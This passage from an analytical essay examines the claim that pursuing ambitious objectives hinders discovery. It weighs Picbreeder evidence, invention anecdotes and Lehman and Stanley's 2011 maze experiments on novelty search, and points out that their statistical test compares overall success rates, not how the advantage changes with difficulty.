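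The word "ambitious" causes a similar difficulty. If an objective counts as ambitious only when nobody can identify the steps towards it, the strong claim is true almost by definition. To be testable, the claim needs a measure of ambition that doesn't depend on whether the search succeeded.

### Experiments and anecdotes

The first premise is close to a definition. Picbreeder's family trees support the second premise for pictures. The third premise holds for common proxies such as straight-line distance, but not for every possible objective. The maze experiments and the proofs about trap functions support the fourth premise for particular learners.

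Outside such experiments, the argument relies on stories. FoAM's notes on the book include vacuum tubes, which nobody developed for computers, and the microwave oven, which became conceivable when a radar component melted a chocolate bar in Percy Spencer's pocket. Engines also existed before anyone used one to fly. These stories illustrate the second premise, but they don't show that objectives hinder discovery. The Wright brothers, for example, used an existing technology to pursue a fixed objective. The stories also cover only successes, so they don't show how often people without a goal found nothing useful.

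In their 2011 chapter, Lehman and Stanley tested whether objectives mislead more as tasks become harder. They generated 360 random mazes whose shortest routes ranged from 10 to 100 steps, and evolved small programs to steer a robot through them. They ran three methods ten times on each maze: novelty search, selection by distance to the goal, and random selection. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either of the others. All three did worse as the routes got longer, and few mazes with routes of more than 80 steps were reliably solvable by any of them.

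If the strong claim is right, the distance reward should fall further behind novelty search as the route gets longer. But the statistical test that Lehman and Stanley report compares the heights of the lines fitted to the success rates, not their slopes. It shows that novelty search did better overall, but not that its advantage grew as the mazes got harder.
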